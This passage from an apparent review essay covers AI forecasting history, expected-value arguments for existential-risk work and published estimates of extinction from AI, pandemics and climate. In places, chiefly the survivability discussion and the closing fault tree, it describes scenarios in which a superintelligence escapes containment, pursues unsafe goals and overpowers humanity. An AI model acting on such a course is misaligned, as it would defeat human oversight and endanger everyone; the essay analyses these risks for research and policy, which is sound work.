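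Good's own dates slipped repeatedly. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. But Muehlhauser also found that writers exaggerate how wrong the field was. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got several basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent of those who answered thought AI would take more than fifty years to reach adult human level, which meant after 2022.

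Such a poor record is understandable, because forecasters improve by making many similar predictions and soon finding out whether they were right, and nobody can do that for the first human-level machine. Building one may also require ideas that nobody has had yet, and nobody can count how many are missing. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, said in 1977 that it would take conceptual breakthroughs and between five and 500 years.

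The more careful forecasts of the 2010s gave wide ranges. Sotala and Yampolskiy, for example, wrote of AGI arriving in the next twenty to one hundred years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that every kind of prediction needed more uncertainty. The wide ranges reflected this uncertainty, but they also made the forecasts hard to prove wrong. They supported the case for starting research early, since even a modest chance of AGI within twenty years meant there might be too little time to make it safe.

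### How the forecasts compare with events

No machine in late 2026 can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Nursing, electrical work and cooking require reliable hands, which machines still lack, and even in office work the best systems make mistakes that a competent employee would not. This does not contradict the Müller and Bostrom survey, whose median dates were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance and 2040 for a 50 per cent chance.

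The more sceptical forecasts have proved less accurate. The 41 per cent who said in 2006 that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence would have difficulty defending that view now, at least judging by what machines can do. Nearly 18 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence. Most also failed to predict where progress would come from. When they chose the most promising approaches, 48 per cent included cognitive science, the most popular answer, while about 40 per cent included artificial neural networks and 36 per cent included large sets of data. Good came closer in 1965, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

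The clearest case of a forecast that was too slow comes from a 2016 survey by researchers at AI Impacts, Oxford and Yale of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent expected that in about 2026 AI would be able to write a high-school essay that would get a good mark, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. The same people expected machines to beat humans at every task in about 45 years.

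Later forecasts predicted earlier dates. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reported that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had recently moved her median date for AI that would transform the economy from 2050 to 2040. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. A year later, with 2,778 researchers taking part, it was 2047, thirteen years earlier.

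That survey, now three years old, also shows how imprecise such numbers are. The organisers asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* instead of every task, which ought to come at about the same time. The median answer was 2116, nearly seventy years later than the answer for tasks. People who give such different answers to almost the same question do not have a settled forecast. The change between surveys is more informative than any of the dates, because the wording stayed the same.

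### How much AI research does AI do?

AI has begun to improve AI, though so far mostly as a tool that people use. Ord mentions a program from 2016 that found better ways to train neural networks, and one from 2022 that found faster ways to multiply matrices, a calculation these networks depend on. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had sped up part of the software used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. That is about twenty times the saving in the search engine example, but the feedback loop is still very weak.

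The loop has since become stronger. Ord reports that AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code and run experiments that improve AI models step by step. The companies increasingly talk about having each model do more of the work of building the next. Anyone who predicted in 2012 that machines would play no serious part in AI research for generations was wrong.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research has become. Suppose that writing code took half of a research team's time and AI reduced that to nothing. The team would work at most twice as fast, because people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for the results and decide what they mean. Training a large model, for example, takes months.

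Ord thinks people have paid too little attention to this waiting time. He calls it the generation time, meaning the time from one AI to the improved AI that it helps to build. In the table above, the generation time is always a year, so even with falling resistance the machine's ability is enormous but finite at every date. Ability can become infinite at a definite date only if the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero, and Ord doubts that it can. An AI may take only seconds to rewrite the instructions that guide its work, but better training takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

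He finds another course quite plausible, in which growth accelerates as machines replace people in the loop, settles at a high but steady percentage rate once the cycle can get no shorter, and finally levels off. This course would include Thorstad's bottlenecks and limits to growth, but AI could still improve far faster than it does today for a few years.

People may not be able to tell in advance from measurements whether AI progress will keep accelerating. If a model's ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, that would be alarming, but it would not show how long the acceleration could last. Near the border between growth that speeds up and growth that fades, tiny differences determine the result, and existing tests of AI are much too rough to detect them. METR, for example, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that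 AI can complete. This time has grown at least exponentially, and the best systems now often finish programming tasks that would take such a person a day or more. But Ord points out that even a perfect score on such tasks would not mean that a system was as intelligent as a person, because it might still be poor at learning from experience or at producing original ideas.

The early writers usually imagined that a machine would reach human level first and then begin to improve itself. In practice, AI was already speeding up its own development while it was still worse than most adults at many ordinary jobs. If that continues, there may be no single moment to measure Bostrom's takeoff from. People would also have more warning than Yudkowsky expected, although they could have trouble recognising when the faster phase had started.

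## Why did an uncertain and perhaps small chance seem worth acting on?

Many researchers who wanted to act before the forecasts became clearer started from a comparison by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

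If only the people alive at the time count, the majority is right, because the first war kills 99 people for every extra person who dies in the second. Parfit also counted everyone who might live later. He pointed out that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation was only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. The survivors of the first war might rebuild, and their descendants might live through the rest of that history, but the second war would leave no survivors.

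### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom turned the comparison into a calculation in his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about 100 years, there could be 10^16 future lives (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 1 in 100 million, or 10^-8, so the expected value of cutting the risk of extinction by that much is:

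10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

That is 100 million lives. For simplicity, Bostrom's calculation assumes that most lives are good, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or whether the person would have existed anyway.

He also gave a much larger figure. If people's descendants spread through space and lived as computer software, he estimated that there could be at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being correct and imagined cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10^-20. He valued that cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. But a reader who repeated the sum in a forum post, *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, got a different answer:

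10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30

The reader was right, and Bostrom's figure was too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting it strengthens his conclusion, but it is a little worrying that so large a mistake makes no practical difference, because it means hardly any evidence about the size of the future could change the advice.

A more serious problem with the smaller calculation is that humanity would have to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries, to produce 10^16 lives. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* treats this problem as one of several ways in which such estimates become inflated. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent in every century, humanity would last about 100 centuries on average, which gives about 10^11 lives. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth about 1,000 lives, not 100 million.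 For humanity to have one chance in 100 million of lasting the full billion years, the average risk per century would have to be below about two in a million.

The usual reply, discussed in the Thorstad interview *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, is that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will be much safer afterwards. Bostrom expected this because self-sufficient colonies in space would prevent a disaster on a single planet from killing everyone, fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee the remaining dangers. The enormous figures therefore depend on a second forecast, that the risk will soon fall almost to nothing and stay there for millions of years.

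### The rule of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from these numbers, which he called maxipok, to "maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. If waiting ten years to build a superintelligence would raise the chance of a safe result from 90 to 91 per cent, maxipok favours waiting, even if the machine would have cured many diseases in that time.

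The rule differs from the better-known maximin principle, under which people choose the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so every action has much the same worst case. Bostrom joked that, under maximin, everyone should therefore start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that following maxipok can be a mistake even for people who care mostly about the distant future. They imagine that terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasted. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it guarantees 95, but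 someone following maxipok would still accept it.

Bostrom had said that the idea of existential risk was most useful if likely futures were either very good or very bad, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. For example, groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, and the result could be anywhere from nearly worthless to excellent. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, replied that the rule might still be a useful guide even if the strong version of it is false. The dispute affects which AI problems to work on more than whether to work on AI. MacAskill and Assadi also want people to prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, which could be worth doing even if nobody expected extinction.

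### Dangers without a track record

A calculation like Bostrom's requires a probability, but nobody had measured the probability of an AI disaster. Bostrom saw reason enough to act because the available evidence could not rule out a disaster, as was the case before the first atomic bomb test.

He also distrusted very low estimates, following a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in every thousand such analyses contains a serious mistake. If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening when the analysis is wrong, its overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, or ten thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason not to rely on a single reassuring calculation. But the 1 per cent must also be estimated, and for AI that was a matter of judgement.

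Martin Rees argued for more attention to such dangers without any calculations about future people. In *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), he complained that people in rich countries worry too much about plane crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, and too little about disasters that have never happened but would devastate the world if they happened once. When the World Economic Forum (2014) asked what he hoped the new Cambridge centre would achieve, he said that governments and companies were in denial about such risks.

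In *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks* (2013), Rees argued that past survival should not reassure anyone, because societies have survived storms, earthquakes and disease for thousands of years but have lived with the new technological threats for only a short time. His main example was the Cold War. At one point in the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Rees compared this to Russian roulette, which is not a sensible game even though most players survive.

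A long record of survival gives stronger evidence than a short one that a risk is low, and there was no record for superintelligent machines. Our species is at least 2,000 centuries old. If natural disasters had a 1 per cent chance of wiping it out in each century, it would have had about two chances in a billion of lasting this long, so the natural risk is almost certainly much lower. This inference is a little weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could make it. By contrast, if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the world would still have had about an even chance of reaching 2013 without one.

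Rees's argument supports studying new technologies in general, but he mentions AI only near the end of the essay, as "another SF scenario".

### Counting only people now alive

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Jason Matheny calculated what protection from extinction might be worth, using asteroids as his example. He estimated that a $20 billion defence system would save years of life for about $2.50 each. The cost was that low mostly because he counted future generations. But even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway, he wrote, the usual ways of valuing a life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence.

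RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) contrasts that sum with one from the journalist Bryan Walsh, who valued every present and future life at $50,000. On that basis, it would make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world economy. An argument that counts all possible people can therefore justify impossible levels of spending as well as a sensible programme.

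Carl Shulman, formerly of the Oxford institute, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley start from this problem in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). (Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously.) They argue that no democratic government could adopt a policy that put possible future people first, because it might have to cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. They also criticise Matheny for including future generations when calculating the cost per life saved, then comparing that cost with the limits that governments use for ordinary spending.

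Their own case uses the methods that American officials apply to road safety. They describe a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Economists usually value later benefits less than immediate ones, and discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces the figure to $646 billion. That still exceeds the programme's cost, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

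The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The estimate is an informed guess, and the programme would not pay for itself if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. But AI accounts for only a small part of the cost, at most $10 billion. On the same assumptions, that money would be well spent if it prevented a catastrophe in about one world in 65,000.

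The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its national income to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or about 5 per cent of national income a year for twenty years. His full model allows for doubts about how much the money would achieve. In most of the cases he considers, it still justifies spending at least 1 per cent of national income, even with no value placed on future generations.

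Counting only people now alive makes the stakes much smaller than Bostrom's. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that the 7.6 billion people alive when it was written had 247 billion years of life ahead of them, or about 32 years each. Reducing the risk of immediate extinction by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would then save 76 lives in expectation. The date of extinction also becomes very important, because most people now alive will be dead in a century anyway. This view therefore gives a strong reason to work on AI if superintelligence is twenty years away, but a weak one if it is a hundred.

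### Choosing between causes

Effective altruists chose between AI and other causes by considering how much harm a problem could do (importance), how few resources it already received (neglectedness), and how much progress extra work would make (tractability). Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* (2013), an early example of this approach, considers how bad an impact could be, what a donor could pay for, and who else is working on the problem. Asteroids ranked high on importance, and funding telescopes to find them was a practical way to help. But NASA and Congress were already involved, so a donor would add less than in a field that nobody else was funding.

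Effective altruists later expressed the test as a multiplication:

good done per extra dollar = good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem × percentage of the problem solved by 1 per cent more resources × percentage increase in resources from an extra dollar

The amount already spent on preventing a disaster can easily outweigh a difference in probability. Suppose that one disaster has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone and the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing it. Another has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the world spends $10 million a year on it. If doubling the spending on either would remove a hundredth of its risk, and smaller increases would remove proportionally less, a donor with $10 million would do 25 times as much good by choosing the less likely disaster.

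Only a handful of people were working on AI safety full time in 2012, so one new researcher enlarged the field by several per cent. Climate change already received far more attention and money. This difference could be a reason to prioritise AI even for people who thought an engineered pandemic was more likely than an AI catastrophe.

For AI, tractability was the weakest of the three factors. Nobody could say what percentage of the problem a new researcher would solve, and a problem may be neglected because everyone who has looked at it thinks there is nothing useful to do. If tractability is close to zero, the product of the three is too. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, went to seminars on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* while Bostrom was writing it. He later told 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, that he had since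 seen how much the early work on misaligned AI had mattered. That is some evidence that the early work was worth doing, though it comes from someone close to the project, and the work could have been influential without making AI safer. Fear of dangerous AI also helped to start OpenAI. The field has since grown so much that a new researcher adds a far smaller percentage to it than in 2012.

### Pascal's mugging

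In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly false, but a victim who decides by expected value apparently has to pay, because the stranger can always name a number large enough to make up for the low probability. In 2009 Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet.

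Bostrom's larger calculation has the same structure, with a reduction in risk of one part in 10^20 yielding 10^30 lives. He acknowledged in a footnote that extremely small chances and infinite values raised unsolved problems.

Those who worried about AI usually replied, as Price did, that their probabilities were not tiny. This answers only half the objection. Even if the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent, the chance that one person's donation will prevent it could be minute. A single vote in a national election also has a minute chance of changing the result, and few people regard voting as a case of Pascal's mugging. But voters know how officials count the votes, and that a vote for a candidate helps that candidate. Someone who paid for a paper on AI safety in 2012 could not be nearly so sure of helping.

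Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, suggested a more general defence in 2011. He argued that the less evidence there is for an estimate of expected value, the more people should adjust it towards what similar efforts usually achieve. A mugger's promise then counts for almost nothing, however large it is. Estimates of the value of AI research would also shrink, although nobody knew which efforts to count as similar.

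Another solution is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a happy, peaceful society of a hundred billion people. They suggest that, on a common-sense view, no future is good enough to justify giving up this society for a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction and a small chance of reaching that future. With such a limit, no promised reward could justify a large sacrifice if the probability of the reward was low enough.

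But MacAskill and Assadi reject the solution, partly because it is hard to believe that there is also a limit to how bad suffering can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If good has a limit and bad does not, even a minuscule chance that somebody will fill the universe with suffering outweighs all the good that humanity could do, and extinction seems desirable. Nobody has yet found a rule that lets us ignore the mugger without leading to other strange results.

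### People who may never exist

Some philosophers reject the first step of Parfit's comparison, because people who never exist cannot miss their lives. Bostrom mentioned James Lenman, who argued that it largely does not matter when humanity dies out, as long as it does not happen too soon. Bostrom replied that there are other reasons for wanting humanity to continue, and quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project that people have reason to carry on, much as they carry on projects in their own lives. On this view extinction would be a great loss, but the loss could not be calculated by multiplying the value of one life by 10^16 future lives.

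Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, raise a different objection. They accept that future people count as much as present ones but question whether the population would recover from the first of Parfit's wars. In standard economic models, the number of children people have may depend on their wages and wealth, but not directly on the size of the population. If a war destroyed half the people and half the factories, houses and machines, each survivor would have as much capital as before and earn the same wage. Families would have as many children as they would have had without the war, so the population would permanently be half what it would otherwise have been.

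If the same were true of a war that destroyed 99 per cent of both, that war would remove 99 per cent of all future people. Killing everyone would remove only 1 per cent more. The greater difference would then be between peace and the 99 per cent war, as most people think.

An older model, named after Thomas Malthus, supports Parfit's view better. In this model, land and other natural resources limit the population, so the survivors, who have more land each, raise larger families and eventually fill the world again. Most economists think the model does not describe modern families, who have had fewer children as they have become richer. But nobody knows how the survivors of such a war would live, and over a billion years even a slight tendency to grow back would restore the population.

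Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that other things might be as good a use of money as preventing extinction, not that preventing it is unimportant. They calculate that saving lives with mosquito nets, while giving each person saved about $40,000 of capital, could produce more than 1,000 times as many future lives per dollar as work against biological threats. They warn readers not to take this figure literally, and the same warning applies to the case for preventing extinction, which uses the same kind of astronomical number.

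### The charge of techno-utopianism

Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, who had worked at the Cambridge centre, thought the field's values were too narrow. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) calls the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and describes it as a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanism values developing beings with abilities far beyond those of people today. Total utilitarianism holds that we should create as much well-being as possible, including by adding more happy people. Strong longtermism gives the distant future priority in at least some of our decisions.

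Cremer and Kemp point out that few people hold even one of these beliefs. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp also expect most people to find it strange that Bostrom's definition puts a fair and sustainable future without much new technology in the same category as extinction.

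Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unpopular moral view may still be correct, but they worried about giving a small group so much influence over decisions that affect everyone. Most of the field's researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding came from very rich donors. People who believe that 10^52 lives are at stake might also support extreme measures, such as worldwide surveillance, that create dangers of their own. Bostrom himself had warned in 2013 that governments could use speculative risks to excuse aggression and oppressive security measures. Cremer and Kemp thought good intentions were not enough protection against this danger, and proposed letting groups of ordinary citizens help judge which risks are worth taking.

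Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies much more to the astronomical calculations than to the fear of AI itself. Someone who rejects all three beliefs can still want to avoid being killed by a machine, and most of the arguments about how that might happen do not depend on those beliefs. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of how bad it would be. Shulman and Thornley, who are much more sympathetic to longtermism, also want governments to follow what citizens are willing to pay for. They make an exception for projects such as refuges, which would do little for people now alive but might help civilisation recover after a disaster. Longtermists would first have to persuade the public to pay for such projects.

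## How likely did they think extinction from AI was, beside other causes?

Researchers in this period who estimated the risk of human extinction usually gave advanced AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing it within about a century. They usually thought an engineered pandemic was less likely to kill everyone, and climate change less likely still. This ranking comes largely from three sources: a poll at an Oxford conference in 2008, a report for a Swedish foundation in 2015, and a book by the philosopher Toby Ord in 2020. Members of the Oxford institute worked on all three, and all the figures for AI are personal judgements.

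### The conference poll of 2008

The Oxford institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008 and passed an informal questionnaire around the participants. They gave their best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone, before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers:

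| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

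Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. They thought superintelligent AI was less likely than a nuclear war or a pandemic to kill a million people, but more likely than either to kill everyone.

The poll did not compare AI with climate change, because climate change was not on its list of risks. Sandberg and Bostrom had not tried to include all the biggest risks, and several respondents added climate disasters, along with a totalitarian world government and resource shortages.

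Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They did not report how many people answered. They also ignored blank answers, which could have raised the medians if some people left blanks because they thought the chance was zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably also consider such catastrophes more likely than most people do.

The figure for nanotechnology is a reason for caution about the whole table. The participants were well informed, yet they gave weapons built by molecular machines the same figure as AI. In the eighteen years since, AI has advanced enormously, while the technology for such weapons has hardly advanced at all. Nobody has made them, and researchers now discuss them much less, although there is plenty of time left before 2100.

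### Would anyone survive?

Dividing the median chance of extinction by the median chance of a billion deaths gives 100 per cent for AI, 20 per cent for an engineered pandemic, 10 per cent for nuclear war and 1 per cent for a natural pandemic. Taken at face value, these figures mean that any AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone, but only one in five engineered pandemics on that scale would.

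This fits what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued. Unlike a virus, a superintelligence that had defeated humanity could look for the people it had missed, and it would have no reason to stop at a billion deaths. The question also covered only superintelligent AI, so it left out wars and accidents involving weaker systems, which would be more likely to leave survivors.

But medians cannot strictly be divided in this way, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Even when the same person is in the middle on both, the others may hold very different views. Suppose Ann gives AI a 5 per cent chance of killing a billion people and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Bob's answers are 50 and 10 per cent, and Carol's are 4 and 0.1 per cent. The median is 5 per cent for both questions, which suggests that such a disaster would kill everyone. Only Ann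 thinks so. Bob thinks that four out of five such disasters would leave survivors, and Carol thinks that nearly all of them would.

The 2008 figures are therefore only weak evidence that respondents saw AI as all or nothing. The 2015 report states that view explicitly.

### The "12 Risks" report

In February 2015, the Stockholm-based Global Challenges Foundation published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. In it, Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute collected the best estimates they could find and gave two probabilities for most of the risks. One was for the "infinite threshold", a disaster so large that it could set off the collapse of civilisation, such as a pandemic that kills two billion people. The other was for an "infinite impact", which is the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers.

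They gave AI a probability of 0 to 10 per cent at both levels. They wrote that most experts assumed an AI able to do the lesser damage could probably do the greater damage too. The foundation's shorter summary, also called *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, describes extremely intelligent AI as a unique risk because extinction is more likely than a lesser disaster.

The estimates for the other risks are much lower for an infinite impact than for reaching the threshold. Synthetic biology, the design of new or altered organisms, had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the threshold and a 0.01 per cent chance of an infinite impact. An ordinary global pandemic had a 5 per cent chance of reaching the threshold but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of an infinite impact, partly because disease leaves buildings, machines and most of the natural world intact for the survivors. For extreme climate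 change, the figures were 5 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

These probabilities cover the next 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200 because its effects can take decades or longer to appear. Halving the climate figures would not give a fair estimate for the first century, since much of the danger would come in the second.

A range of 0 to 10 per cent is too wide to be much use for ranking AI against the other risks. AI would be a thousand times as likely as synthetic biology to cause an infinite impact if the top figure were right, and the least dangerous item on the list if the bottom one were. Pamlin and Armstrong called all their numbers "placeholder estimates", described those for AI as "guesstimates by interested experts", and wrote that less was known about AI than about any other risk. They added that the only estimates came from a small group that included many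 people with a passion for AI.

The figure for synthetic biology is also hard to reconcile with the 2008 poll. The median respondent in Oxford gave an engineered pandemic a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, which is 200 times the 2015 figure. The 2015 figure should be higher, since it covers a slightly longer period and includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. The gap reflects different methods more than any change in the risk over those seven years. The poll recorded conference participants' guesses, while Pamlin and Armstrong used estimates of how pathogens might be used in war and what extra properties they would need to be so destructive. If a change of method can alter an answer by a factor of 200, a twofold or threefold difference between AI and engineered pandemics means very little.

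### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford institute, published the decade's best-known list of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six from all causes, one in ten from AI whose goals do not match people's, and one in 30 from engineered pandemics (ÓhÉigeartaigh, *Extinction of the human species*, 2025). His estimate for climate change was about one in 1,000.

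ÓhÉigeartaigh describes Ord's figure for AI as a chance of extinction, but Ord was estimating something broader. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) points out that Ord's definition of existential risk, like Bostrom's, includes disasters that people survive but never recover from. His estimate for extinction alone must therefore be somewhat lower.

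The three sources compare as follows:

| Source | Outcome | Period | AI | Engineered pandemic | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | Until 2100 | 5% | 2% | Not asked |
| *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years (climate: 200) | 0–10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Ord | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | 10% | About 3% | About 0.1% |

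Ord said that his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude, not a precise probability. If each could be about three times too high or too low, the true figure could be between 3 and 30 per cent for AI and between 1 and 10 per cent for engineered pandemics. Because these ranges overlap, his estimates do not firmly rank AI above engineered pandemics, though they do rank it above climate change, for which his estimate was 100 times lower.

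ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total of one in six is close to the 19 per cent in the 2008 poll. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three lists came from people who had discussed the subject with each other for years. Ord worked at the institute that had run the poll, and Pamlin and Armstrong thank both him and Sandberg as contributors to the 2015 report.

### How people arrive at such numbers

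In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) examined how researchers arrive at such numbers, reviewing 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Forty-five per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without reference to specific data or models.

The simplest method is to ask a group of people and take the middle answer. This can work well if each person has some information and judges independently. When people have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority in a group of three will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But if all 101 believe the same mistake from the same book, asking all of them is no better than asking one. Beard and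 colleagues point out that researchers often run these polls at conferences, where the participants know and influence each other.

Other estimates each come from a single person. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. A year later Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. The economist Nicholas Stern, in a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century. Stern used this figure to decide how much weight to give to benefits in the distant future and did not intend it as a forecast.

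Beard and colleagues complain that people who give such estimates seldom show how they get from the evidence to the number. They also note that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, though few of these estimators mention having had any. Yet journalists and officials often prefer one famous person's figure to a group's, and Ord's one in six has been quoted far more often than most surveys.

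Estimating risk from data still requires judgement. Beard and colleagues describe two groups of scientists who estimated the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza. Both used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it would then escape and spread. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they chose different inputs.

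### A fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into parts. A fault tree puts the accident at the top and works down through its possible causes. Where an AND gate joins several conditions, all of them must hold for the failure above to happen. Where an OR gate joins them, any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI. At its top are six conditions, joined by AND gates:

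1. A machine can in principle improve itself until it becomes superintelligent.
2. People build a machine that starts this process.
3. Containment fails, and a superintelligence becomes powerful enough to overcome humanity.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

If any one of these conditions were missing, this kind of catastrophe would not happen. Lower branches show how each condition could arise. For example, people might build the self-improving machine by copying a whole human brain, which would mean scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. They might also build what Barrett and Baum call a self-improvement specialist, a machine that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. The systems of 2026 are much closer to this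 specialist than to a copied brain.

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree because they thought many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They wanted to show where people could intervene. A review board might stop a dangerous project before anyone builds the machine, and restrictions on what the machine can do might prevent it from gaining power.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, then turned the six conditions into a formula:

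P(catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

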